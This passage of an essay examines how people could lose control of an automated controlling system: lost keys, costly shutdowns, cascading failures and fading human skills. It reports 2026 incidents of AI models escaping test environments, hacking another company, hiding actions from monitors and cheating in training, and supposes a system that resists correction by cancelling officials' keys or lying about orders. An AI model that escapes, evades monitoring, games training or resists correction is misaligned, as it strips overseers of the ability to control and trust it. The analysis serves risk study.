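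The wallet owners still had all their keys, but they had lost the interface, because the code that would have acted on their approval was gone. Parity couldn't connect the wallets to a new library. *ÆGIS* (2020), a paper on protecting smart contracts, notes that each wallet had the old library's address written into its code as a constant, and nobody could change that code.

*Reparo* (2020), a proposal for repairing blockchains, would undo the transaction that destroyed the library, and finds that this would not disrupt other transactions. But the repair would have needed a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that the people who run its computers have to adopt together. If some refuse, the network can split in two. The cryptocurrency researcher Patrick McCorry, quoted by Fortune (2017), saw no other way to reactivate the contract.

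Nobody was entitled to order a hard fork. Parity's developers argued for one without success, as Fortune (2019) reported. In the discussion of *EIP-999*, a proposal to restore the library, one opponent objected that a special minority would get to choose which transactions are valid. The objection is serious, because people hold money on such a network partly because no official can reverse a payment. But most of the people whose ether stayed frozen under this principle had done nothing wrong. *EIP-XXXX*, a later proposal to restore the library, says that the great majority of those affected were not Parity, and that the ether has been irrecoverable ever since. A group of early users affected by the bug have drafted their own recovery scheme, the *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol (EFRP)*. It would destroy the frozen ether and provide relief to its owners, but only for flaws in contracts and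 not for users' own mistakes.

This was an unusual failure of legal authority. The people who run Ethereum's computers could have agreed to restore the library at any time since, and no technical barrier would have stopped them. A controlling system that needed the consent of forty governments for any change to its instructions could be just as hard to repair, even if all forty still existed.

### How keys disappear over time

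People can also lose passwords or keys without any dispute, bug or attack. As an illustration, suppose that seven people each hold one key to the controlling system, which accepts a command only if five of them agree. Each key has an independent 3% chance of being lost in any year, through death, carelessness or broken hardware, and nobody replaces lost keys.

After t years, each of the seven keys survives with probability s = 0.97^t. People can still issue a command if at least five keys survive, which has probability s⁷ + 7s⁶(1 − s) + 21s⁵(1 − s)². The three terms cover the cases in which seven, six and five keys are left. The probability is about 73% after 10 years, about 50% after 15, about 10% after 30 and under 1% after 50.

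After the third loss, four people would still have working keys, but they could no longer command the system. Each of them might still believe that the arrangement was sound, and they would find out otherwise only when they tried to give a command. If the system ran well, that might not happen for decades.

Accepting a command from any single key-holder helps a great deal. So does keeping the five-key rule but replacing lost keys at the end of every year, as long as five are left to approve the replacements.

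| Years | Five of seven needed, no replacement | Any one of seven enough, no replacement | Five of seven needed, replacement every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | over 99% | 99% |
| 30 | 10% | 97% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 82% | 96% |

Under the single-key rule, bribing one holder or stealing one key is enough to take over the system. Replacing lost keys each year avoids that risk, and command is lost only if three or more keys disappear within the same year, which has a chance of less than 0.1%. The replacement has to be frequent, because if the holders replaced lost keys only once every ten years, the chance of still having command after 50 years would be about 21%.

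All these figures would be worse if the losses had a common cause. Seven officials who work in one capital could die in the same war, and seven keys stored on the same model of device could fail from the same defect. Replacing keys every year doesn't help if a single event destroys three of them before they can be replaced.

Renewal also creates the power to decide who gets a key. A president who appoints the replacements could gain control of the keys by waiting for enough vacancies. An impostor can try to pass as a holder who has lost a key. If the controlling system keeps the records of deaths and identities, it would in effect determine who is entitled to command it. Hacking Distributed describes a similar risk in a proposal to let people revive deleted contracts on Ethereum. A contract's creators could bring it back with different code, and users who trusted the old version might send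 money to them.

Arbitrum, a network connected to Ethereum, has accepted some of this risk. Its Security Council froze 30,765.67 ether after an exploit, and a proposal to release the money went to a vote of the wider community, according to *26 May, 2026* (2026), a roundup of votes on the network's forum. The roundup also reports that the results of a council election had taken effect. Arbitrum therefore has people who can intervene, which Ethereum lacked when the Parity library disappeared, and a regular way to replace them. Its users must trust the council not to freeze their money without good cause.

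### Design, neglect, accident and resistance

The Parity wallets froze because of design, neglect and accident. Ethereum's designers had deliberately made contracts impossible to edit, and Parity neglected a warning for three months. Then a user who claimed to have meant no harm took over the code library the wallets relied on and destroyed it. If Parity had acted on the warning, a stranger could not have taken over the library. If the wallets had been able to switch to another library, the accident would have been only a nuisance. Earlier choices like these decide whether anyone can undo a lock-out, though investigators may settle on the last event as its cause.

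Founders who deliberately shut people out of the controls to prevent misuse also give up the power to correct their own mistakes, and they do so without asking the people who will have to live with those mistakes. Neglect is probably the most likely of these causes over long periods, because it requires no decision. A ministry might put off appointing a new key-holder until after the budget, much as San Francisco's manager put off confronting his engineer, and each delay looks harmless at the time. The engineers who understood the commands may retire in the same years, so the skill to use the controls is lost along with access to them.

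In an accidental lock-out such as Facebook's, nothing works against the people trying to get back in. A system that resisted might cancel the keys of officials who planned to change its goals, or tell them that an order was dangerous when it wasn't. A capable system would not necessarily resist, so this argument applies only if it does.

No machine resisted in any of the three lock-outs, but Childs's case gives some idea of what a capable opponent inside the system can do. He knew which recovery methods his colleagues would try and had blocked them in advance. He had also set the core routers to report anyone else who tried to log in, and from where. The city got its network back from him within two weeks, probably in part because he was in jail facing trial, with bail set at $5 million. A controlling system can't be jailed, and if it also ran police communications and court records, officials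 might struggle even to organise a response.

People who are locked out might not know why, and the right response depends on the cause. When the system rejects an order, the key may have expired, the software may have a fault, or the system may be resisting. If the cause is an expired key or a fault, engineers can openly try one method after another, and a failed attempt usually only wastes time. But if the system is resisting, each failed attempt would reveal a method that it could then block.

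## Why stopping the system becomes too costly

Officials who can turn the system off may still leave it running, because once a city gets its water, food and medicines through the system, a shutdown could kill more people than the fault they wanted to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki regard off switches as a practical safeguard in many settings, but a shutdown works only if people notice the danger in time, can trace it to machines within their reach, and can stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. They add that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access it needs to intervene, yet find intervening harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

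### Reserve time and restoration time

When the system stops, people live on what they have stored until someone can supply them by other means. A necessity's reserve time is how long people can live after its supply stops, and its restoration time is how long it takes to supply it again without the system. A population can survive the stop only if restoration time is shorter than reserve time for every necessity, because a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another.

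Suppose a city has enough water for 3 days, food for 14 and medicines for 28, and engineers need 10 days to restore each supply. Food and medicines would last, but the water would run out a week too early. That alone rules out stopping the system, however much food the city stores. Rationing might help, since three days' water would last more than ten if everyone used less than 30% of the usual amount from the first hour. But people in tall buildings would still need pumps to get their water.

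Restoration times can also add up. If the waterworks needs electricity, and engineers take 4 days to restore power and 6 more to get the pumps working, the water comes back after 10 days.

Official figures suggest that the assumed three days of water is, if anything, too high. The Ten States Standards, which several American states use to design waterworks, set the normal minimum storage at one day's average consumption for systems that don't also supply water for firefighting. In March 2025 the European Commission encouraged households to keep essential supplies for at least 72 hours, but this doesn't show what they actually have at home. Oil reserves are much larger. Net importers in the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, but the oil is of little use in a stop if nobody can pump, refine and deliver it.

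Britain has an official target for restarting a dead grid by which its grid operator must be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. A city with three days of water would be safe if its waterworks were among the first 60% of demand restored, but not if they had to wait until the fifth day. Damage to equipment could make restoration take far longer. Hendrycks and colleagues note, in discussing cyberattacks, that power surges can burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

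A system that works well tends to shorten the time reserves last and lengthen the time restoration takes. A shop that gets a delivery every morning has little reason to pay for a warehouse, so reserves shrink. Staff have kept some plants running by hand in past emergencies, but crews get slower at this if they never do it. Nobody would notice either change on an ordinary day. The restoration time would also be hard to measure in advance. Even Facebook had never rehearsed losing its entire backbone, and a government is unlikely to black out a country to test how long a restart takes.

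### How failures spread between networks

Restoration is slow partly because networks depend on each other. A power station may take instructions from servers that draw electricity from the same grid. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which one power station fails and the servers that depend on it stop, which shuts down more power stations, until more than half the system is blacked out.

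*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul, 2009) models this process mathematically. Each node in one network, such as a power station, depends on a partner in the other, such as a server. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When a few nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. This cuts other nodes off from the main body of the second network, so the partners of those nodes fail in the first. The damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

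In a large random network whose nodes have k links on average, the share S of nodes in the main body satisfies S = 1 − e^(−kS), and a main body exists only if k is above 1. When two such networks depend on each other, a node has to be connected in both, so S = (1 − e^(−kS))². A main body then exists only if k is at least about 2.45.

Near that threshold, coupled networks in the model can lose a few connections with moderate damage and then collapse completely after losing a few more. With an average of 2.5 links per node, about 62% of the nodes in the coupled networks keep working. With 2.4, practically none do, although either network alone would keep about 88% of its nodes connected. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a wide spread in the number of links per node, with a few very well-connected hubs, protects a single network against random failures but makes coupled networks more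 vulnerable, because a hub can fail when the poorly connected node it depends on fails.

Real networks have batteries, spare generators and repair crews, which this simple model leaves out. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that applying the model to infrastructure requires evidence about the actual dependencies and protective measures. A telephone exchange with eight hours of battery power keeps working when the grid fails, so engineers can use it to coordinate the restart. If the batteries run out first, though, poor communications slow the repairs needed to get the exchange working again.

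Failures that spread between networks make it harder to stop a controlling system one sector at a time. A government might try to limit the damage by ending the system's control of the power grid but leaving it in charge of the water supply, but the water pumps would still lose power when the grid failed. Shutting the system down completely would disrupt every network at once.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives some idea of how long recovery can take. At 12:33 in the afternoon Spanish time, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power. The Spanish government reported that 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60% of the country's demand, had disappeared within five seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the blackout to a cascade of excess voltage, in which generators disconnected, raising the voltage and causing more to disconnect.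 Trains stopped, and mobile phones lost service in many places as backup batteries ran down. According to ENTSO-E, operators restored the Portuguese transmission grid shortly after midnight and the Spanish one by about four in the morning, less than 16 hours after the collapse.

That is well within three days, but the Spanish and Portuguese operators had advantages that people would lose in a civilisation-wide stop. They could draw power from the working grids in France and Morocco. They also had hydroelectric plants that could start without outside electricity, and staff who knew how to restart the grid and had the authority to do it.

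On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that run Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines had already crashed and could not restart normally. Technicians often had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were much wider than this share suggests because some of the affected devices belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

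The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, in which one defect disabled many machines at once, unlike the cascade that Buldyrev and colleagues describe. It is probably a better guide to what would happen if someone switched off ten thousand copies of a controlling system together. CrowdStrike removed the cause in little more than an hour, but its customers needed days to recover, even though they had skilled technicians and most of the world's computers were still working.

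### The price of delay

A government might stop the system knowing that some people would die for lack of water, if it expected that leaving the system running would do more harm. This comparison can change while officials are still deciding.

Suppose that stopping the system today would cause half as much harm as it would prevent, and that the harm caused by stopping grows by 10% a year as people rely on the system for more services. Suppose also that the system stays equally dangerous, so the harm prevented is always H. The harm caused by stopping after t years is then 0.5H × 1.1^t. It reaches about 81% of H after five years and equals H when 1.1^t = 2, at t = ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7.3 years. After that, stopping the system causes more harm than it prevents.

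The deadline depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 5% a year the government has about 14 years, and at 20% it has less than four. If the harm also grows by 10% a year, the cost of stopping stays at half the expected harm, and stopping is always worthwhile. The argument therefore holds only if the cost of stopping grows faster than the expected harm, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by its size. This is plausible if the system runs well, because each year without a disaster gives people some reason to think one is less likely. But a system that takes over more services can also do more damage if it goes wrong, which raises the expected harm.

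Each year of waiting can seem to do little harm. In the example, putting off the decision for the first year increases the losses by only 5% of H, and officials learn more about the system. A minister who expects to leave office in four years also has reason to wait, because she would take the blame for the stop, while the disaster would be blamed on her successor. Waiting is a mistake only if people do nothing with the time. A city that spends those years building a second waterworks and training its crew could make a later stop less damaging than an early one. Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures can limit the damage from an interruption.

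### Threats to switch the system off

People who can still turn the system off may threaten to do so to influence the company that operates it, or the system itself if it takes its own shutdown into account when it plans. The threat is credible if, when the time comes, carrying it out would harm people less than giving in.

Suppose a ministry threatens to shut the system down unless the company allows an inspection. If going without the inspection would do the public 40 units of harm and a shutdown would do 20, the company has good reason to comply. Ten years later, a shutdown would do 200 units of harm. The company can now refuse, because both sides know the ministry would rather go without the inspection than without water. The switch still works and the ministry's legal powers are the same, so the ministry may not discover how much influence it has lost until it makes a demand that the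 company doesn't want to meet.

The ministry could make its threat credible again by committing itself in advance. For example, a device could cut the power to the data centres unless inspectors renewed a permit each month. No official would then have to order the shutdown, so the company couldn't count on one backing down. But if an inspector forgot to renew the permit, a city could lose its water. Smaller threats are safer and easier to believe, because a government can bear the consequences of carrying them out. It can refuse permission for new data centres, or take back one service for which it has kept a working backup.

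Unlike the ministry, a rival state could stop the system without cutting off its own people's water. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build AI infrastructure far from population centres, as one way to keep mutual threats of sabotage stable. Distance offers much less protection once the infrastructure runs essential services, because a strike in empty desert could stop the pumps in a city a thousand kilometres away. The rival's threat might remain credible for longer than the ministry's, but carrying it out would do far more harm and be much more likely to start a war. If both states relied on the same system, the attacker would also cut off its own water.

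### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

AI companies can still accept the delays from stopping some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code and decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays" to research from the stricter security. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

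In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped and reached the live internet during these tests. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

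The AI company Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities after it found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the outside tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

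In November Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model, although no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the delay would last six weeks or more, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if security and safety had not improved enough by then, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The delay was still in force at the start of December.

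These cases show that companies can stop work on AI and that people can decide when to restart it. They are much weaker evidence that people could stop a system that controls their infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products during the August pause. The company itself lost money and time, but nobody's supply of food or water depended on the training runs.

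Developers can also pause a training run without damaging it. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating, then resumed from a saved version. If a city goes three days without water, no one can undo the harm by going back to an earlier state.

A laboratory can stop an activity when it is unsure whether something is wrong. If OpenAI's monitoring raises its most serious kind of alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. A water company that followed the same rule would cut off the city's water whenever it couldn't establish within half an hour that such an alarm was false.

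Even in laboratories, the losses from stopping seem to limit how long a pause can last. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help create later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

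Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. If he is right, the pauses so far have been tolerable partly because they were far too short to achieve this.

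The laboratories may also come to depend on the models they would need to stop. OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models. If it then stopped all of them, it would lose most of its defences, so it would have to choose some models to trust and leave them running.

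## How people lose the ability to run things themselves

A government that stops the controlling system needs people who can run the pumps and power stations in its place. If the system has worked well for decades, there may be none left. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word "enfeeblement" for people's growing dependence on AI for mental work they used to do themselves.

The loss takes about a lifetime to complete. Suppose a utility employs 400 engineers, spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and stops hiring on the day the system takes over. The engineers have nothing left to practise on, so their skills start to fade within months. Ten retire each year, which leaves 200 after 20 years and none after 40. If the youngest live to 85, nobody who remembers running the plant will be left 60 years after the takeover.

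If a newcomer needs ten years beside an experienced engineer, the utility can wait until year 30 to restart training, but no later. By then only 100 engineers remain, all over 55, and none has run the plant in three decades.

### How fast skills fade

In a 1998 review of several dozen experiments, the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people who had not used a skill for more than a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of their training. That drop would put an average performer in roughly the bottom 8% of freshly trained people. People lost mental skills faster than physical ones. Many of them had learned the task only for the experiment or on a short course, so an engineer with 30 years' experience would probably forget more slowly.

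Airline pilots are a better guide to experienced workers, because autopilots have done much of their flying for decades. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. If control-room staff are similar, they might remember how to close a valve long after forgetting how to work out which one to close.

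Recent practice seems to matter for the physical skill too. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported a simulator test in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two groups also flew different types of aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap. All these pilots still flew for a living and had to pass regular simulator checks. The studies therefore measure how much skill people keep with a little practice, whereas people shut out of a waterworks would get none.

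The most discussed recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which they look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

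AI may not have caused the fall in adenoma detection. The centres became much busier between the two periods that the study compares. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors could miss more growths, but nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou suspects that other differences between the patients remain.

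With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits, because the doctors who worked without it for comparison had already lost some skill by using it. Zhou doubts that anyone can support this explanation without checking how each trial chose its doctors, and cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

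Even if AI did cause the fall, the study covers one task over three months, among doctors who still worked without AI on many days. It can't show how far the decline would go over ten years, or how quickly the doctors would recover if they lost the tool. A country would also have other doctors who had never used it.

### People who never learn

An engineer who learned to run a plant before the system took over may be able to relearn it, but her successors may never have learned at all. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

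The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. According to Anthropic, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how programmers used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task averaged 39%. Those who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. But each group had only a few programmers, and they chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. InfoQ (2026) notes that the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure long-term skill.

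In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a larger experiment that randomly assigned how students used AI. Nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the no-AI group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Students who got hints did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

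Neither experiment followed people through a career. Both tested individuals, but a society can keep a skill even if most of its members learn it badly, as long as enough people learn it well and pass it on.

### When organisations stop training successors

Companies usually train people by giving them the easy work first. A new engineer watches the gauges on quiet nights, and after a few years her seniors let her deal with a fault. The easy work is often the cheapest to automate. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks can slow later growth, because fewer novices work beside experts and pick up what they know. A manager who abolishes trainee posts saves money the same year, but the shortage of experts appears twenty or thirty years later, under different management.

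People also learn from strangers who solve problems in public. Programmers have long answered each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, report research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Kallel and El Louadi caution that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or on company websites. That would preserve some of the knowledge, but beginners couldn't learn from conversations hidden from them.

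This second stage takes decades because organisations can keep relying on the people they have already trained. It is also easy to miss, since a utility with 200 experienced engineers looks well staffed even if all of them are over 45.

### What the last experts take with them

Experts have what scholars call tacit knowledge, which they have never written down and might be unable to explain. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Published descriptions were available, but he found no laboratory that had succeeded from written sources alone. All the successful ones had been in personal contact with people who had a working laser.

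The American government lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, the code name of a secret material used in some nuclear warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989. About a decade later the government decided to refurbish one of the warheads, the W76, and needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on its Fogbank problems, and the refurbishment fell at least a year behind.

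Part of the trouble, according to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, was that an ingredient used in the 1980s had contained an essential impurity that the original workers didn't know about. The new plant purified the ingredient more thoroughly and so removed the impurity. A retired worker could have described every step correctly and still been unable to explain why the new material was wrong.

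The agency recovered Fogbank with a large budget, trained chemists, surviving records and an industry that could supply equipment. The case is good evidence that an organisation can lose a process within about twenty years, but it also shows that a society with working scientists can recover one. People under a controlling system might have to recover thousands of processes at once, after most of the chemists had gone.

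Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a civilisation can recover without reproducing today's technologies. People who can't run an automated treatment works can still dig wells and boil water, and one person can teach a whole village to do both. But wells would not supply a city of eight million, so many people might die or have to move before simpler methods were enough.

### How many learners a skill needs

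In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how a population can lose a skill that everyone is trying to keep. He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania had apparently given up bone tools and fishing gear after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago.

In the model, each generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most copies are worse than the original. The number α measures how far a typical copy falls short, so it is high for skills that are difficult to copy, and β measures how widely the results are spread. A few learners surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

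−α + β(ε + ln N),

where ε is a constant of about 0.577. A larger group is more likely to contain somebody who surpasses the old master, but the benefit grows slowly. Multiplying the number of learners by ten always adds the same amount, about 2.3β.

Skill holds steady when the expression equals zero, which happens at N = e^(α/β − ε). That is about 12,400 learners if α is 10 times β, and about 91,400 if α is 12 times β. A skill that is one-fifth harder to copy therefore needs more than seven times as many learners.

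Automation could lower N and raise α at the same time. Suppose 40,000 people are learning to run power grids and α/β is 10, so average skill rises by about 1.2β per generation. If AI takes over most of the jobs and only 4,000 people still train, average skill falls by about 1.1β per generation. An AI might also redesign the grid in ways people find harder to understand. If that raised α/β to 12, average skill would fall by about 0.8β per generation even with 40,000 learners. N includes only the people who are trying to learn the skill and can watch the best practitioners, so it can be small even in a world of eight billion people.

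Archaeologists and anthropologists have disputed the model. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that differences in hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population size. On this view, the Tasmanians may have had enough equipment for the way they lived. Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the archaeological evidence in 2016 and concluded that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They also objected that people in small societies often learn from their parents, while the model's result depends on learners seeking out the best practitioner.

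Some evidence supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd reported in 2010 that, among ten Pacific island societies, those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. Maxime Derex and colleagues found in 2013 that larger groups playing a computer game were better at preserving a complicated design. But ten societies make a small sample, and a short game can't show how skills survive for centuries.

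The objection about parents matters less for modern industry, where engineers do look for good teachers. A bigger difference is that engineers have drawings and manuals, so a skill can partly survive a generation in which nobody masters it. Nobody has measured α or β for a modern trade, so the model can't estimate how many grid operators a country needs. It is still useful for showing that a skill can decline even while thousands of people are learning it.

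### A model of knowledge collapse

Henrich's model takes the number of learners as given. Acemoglu and his co-authors built a model in which people choose how much effort to put into learning, and AI changes that choice. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of diseases and specific knowledge of her patient. Working through a difficult case teaches her about both, and a little of what she learns about diseases eventually reaches other doctors. Her reward comes from treating her own patient, so she doesn't consider the benefit to other doctors when choosing how much effort to make.

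In the model, an AI gives a doctor accurate advice about each patient but adds nothing to general knowledge. The doctor puts less effort into learning because she needs it less, so less new general knowledge reaches the next generation. Meanwhile, old knowledge goes out of date, for instance because new diseases appear. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that specific knowledge is useless to someone who has no general knowledge to interpret it with. Doctors therefore gain even less from learning as general knowledge shrinks.

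Whether general knowledge can disappear depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical value is 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%.

This number comes from comparing how quickly the effort needed to maintain general knowledge and the effort people actually make fall when little of that knowledge is left. The effort needed to maintain a small stock X is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so if effort responds to reward with elasticity k, actual effort is proportional to X^(k/2). Suppose people are making just enough effort to maintain a small stock, and the stock then halves. The effort needed falls to 25% of what it was. With an elasticity of 3, actual effort falls to about 35%, which is more than enough, so the stock grows again. With an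 elasticity of 5, it falls to about 18%, so the stock shrinks further.

If the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a certain accuracy, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps a substantial stock, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above that accuracy, general knowledge falls towards zero however much the society starts with. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge never collapses completely, but a more accurate AI still reduces it. Better sharing of what people learn increases general knowledge in every case.

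Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have to qualify for a licence and can be sued for mistakes, so they are less likely to stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. Some people may also use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and publish what they find. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model disappears before the next arrives, and argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change the model's stability results.

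Kallel and El Louadi also dispute the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in a version of the model where AI does add knowledge, the stock of general knowledge settles at a low level instead of zero. But new knowledge helps people run things themselves only if they understand it, and a database of pump designs is no use in a shutdown if nobody can read them.

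The model describes people who still make decisions with an AI's advice, so it fits the years before a full takeover better than the years after. When these people lose their general knowledge, they can no longer use the advice and their decisions get worse, which might alert them to the problem. A controlling system acts without needing people to interpret its advice. As long as the machines hold the knowledge that industry needs, the water keeps running and people get no warning that they have forgotten how to supply it.

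Losing control of the system would also rule out one of the remedies. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent collapse by making the AI's advice less accurate. If the stock of knowledge was already low, the regulator would withhold all advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, and then allow advice again up to a fixed limit. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could agree on this, since no company wants to make its own product worse. People who had lost control of the system could not impose such a limit even if they all agreed.

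### AI as a teacher and an archive

AI could also make skills easier to keep. In a Harvard experiment published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-designed class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. In Henrich's model, a good tutor would lower α. If it lowered α/β from 12 to 10, the skill could survive with 12,400 learners instead of 91,400.

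AI can also help record what experts do. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that each hour she spends adds more to what everyone knows. Sensors could record details that experts have never noticed. If the Oak Ridge plant had kept a chemical analysis of every batch of ingredients, the impurity in Fogbank might have been much easier to find.

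People have worried about this kind of loss before. Kallel and El Louadi recall that in Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Writing turned out to extend people's memory, and printing spread knowledge far more widely. They take this as a reason to expect less harm from AI, but they add that earlier inventions mostly stored or transmitted ideas and left the reasoning to people, whereas AI can also do the reasoning.

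A tutor and an archive don't give people a reason to learn. The Harvard students had a course to pass, but someone who will never be allowed to operate a pump has little reason to spend ten years learning to run a waterworks, however good the teacher is. She would also need a real plant to practise on, and the automated system runs all of them.

The archive can become useless. If the system has rebuilt the waterworks three times since the last engineer retired, her recordings describe machines that no longer exist. And if the tutor and the archive run on the controlling system, people depend on that system for the knowledge they would need to replace it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep such tools separate. In its model, learning about at least one subject gets worse when one global AI system replaces specialised local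 ones that pool people's knowledge.

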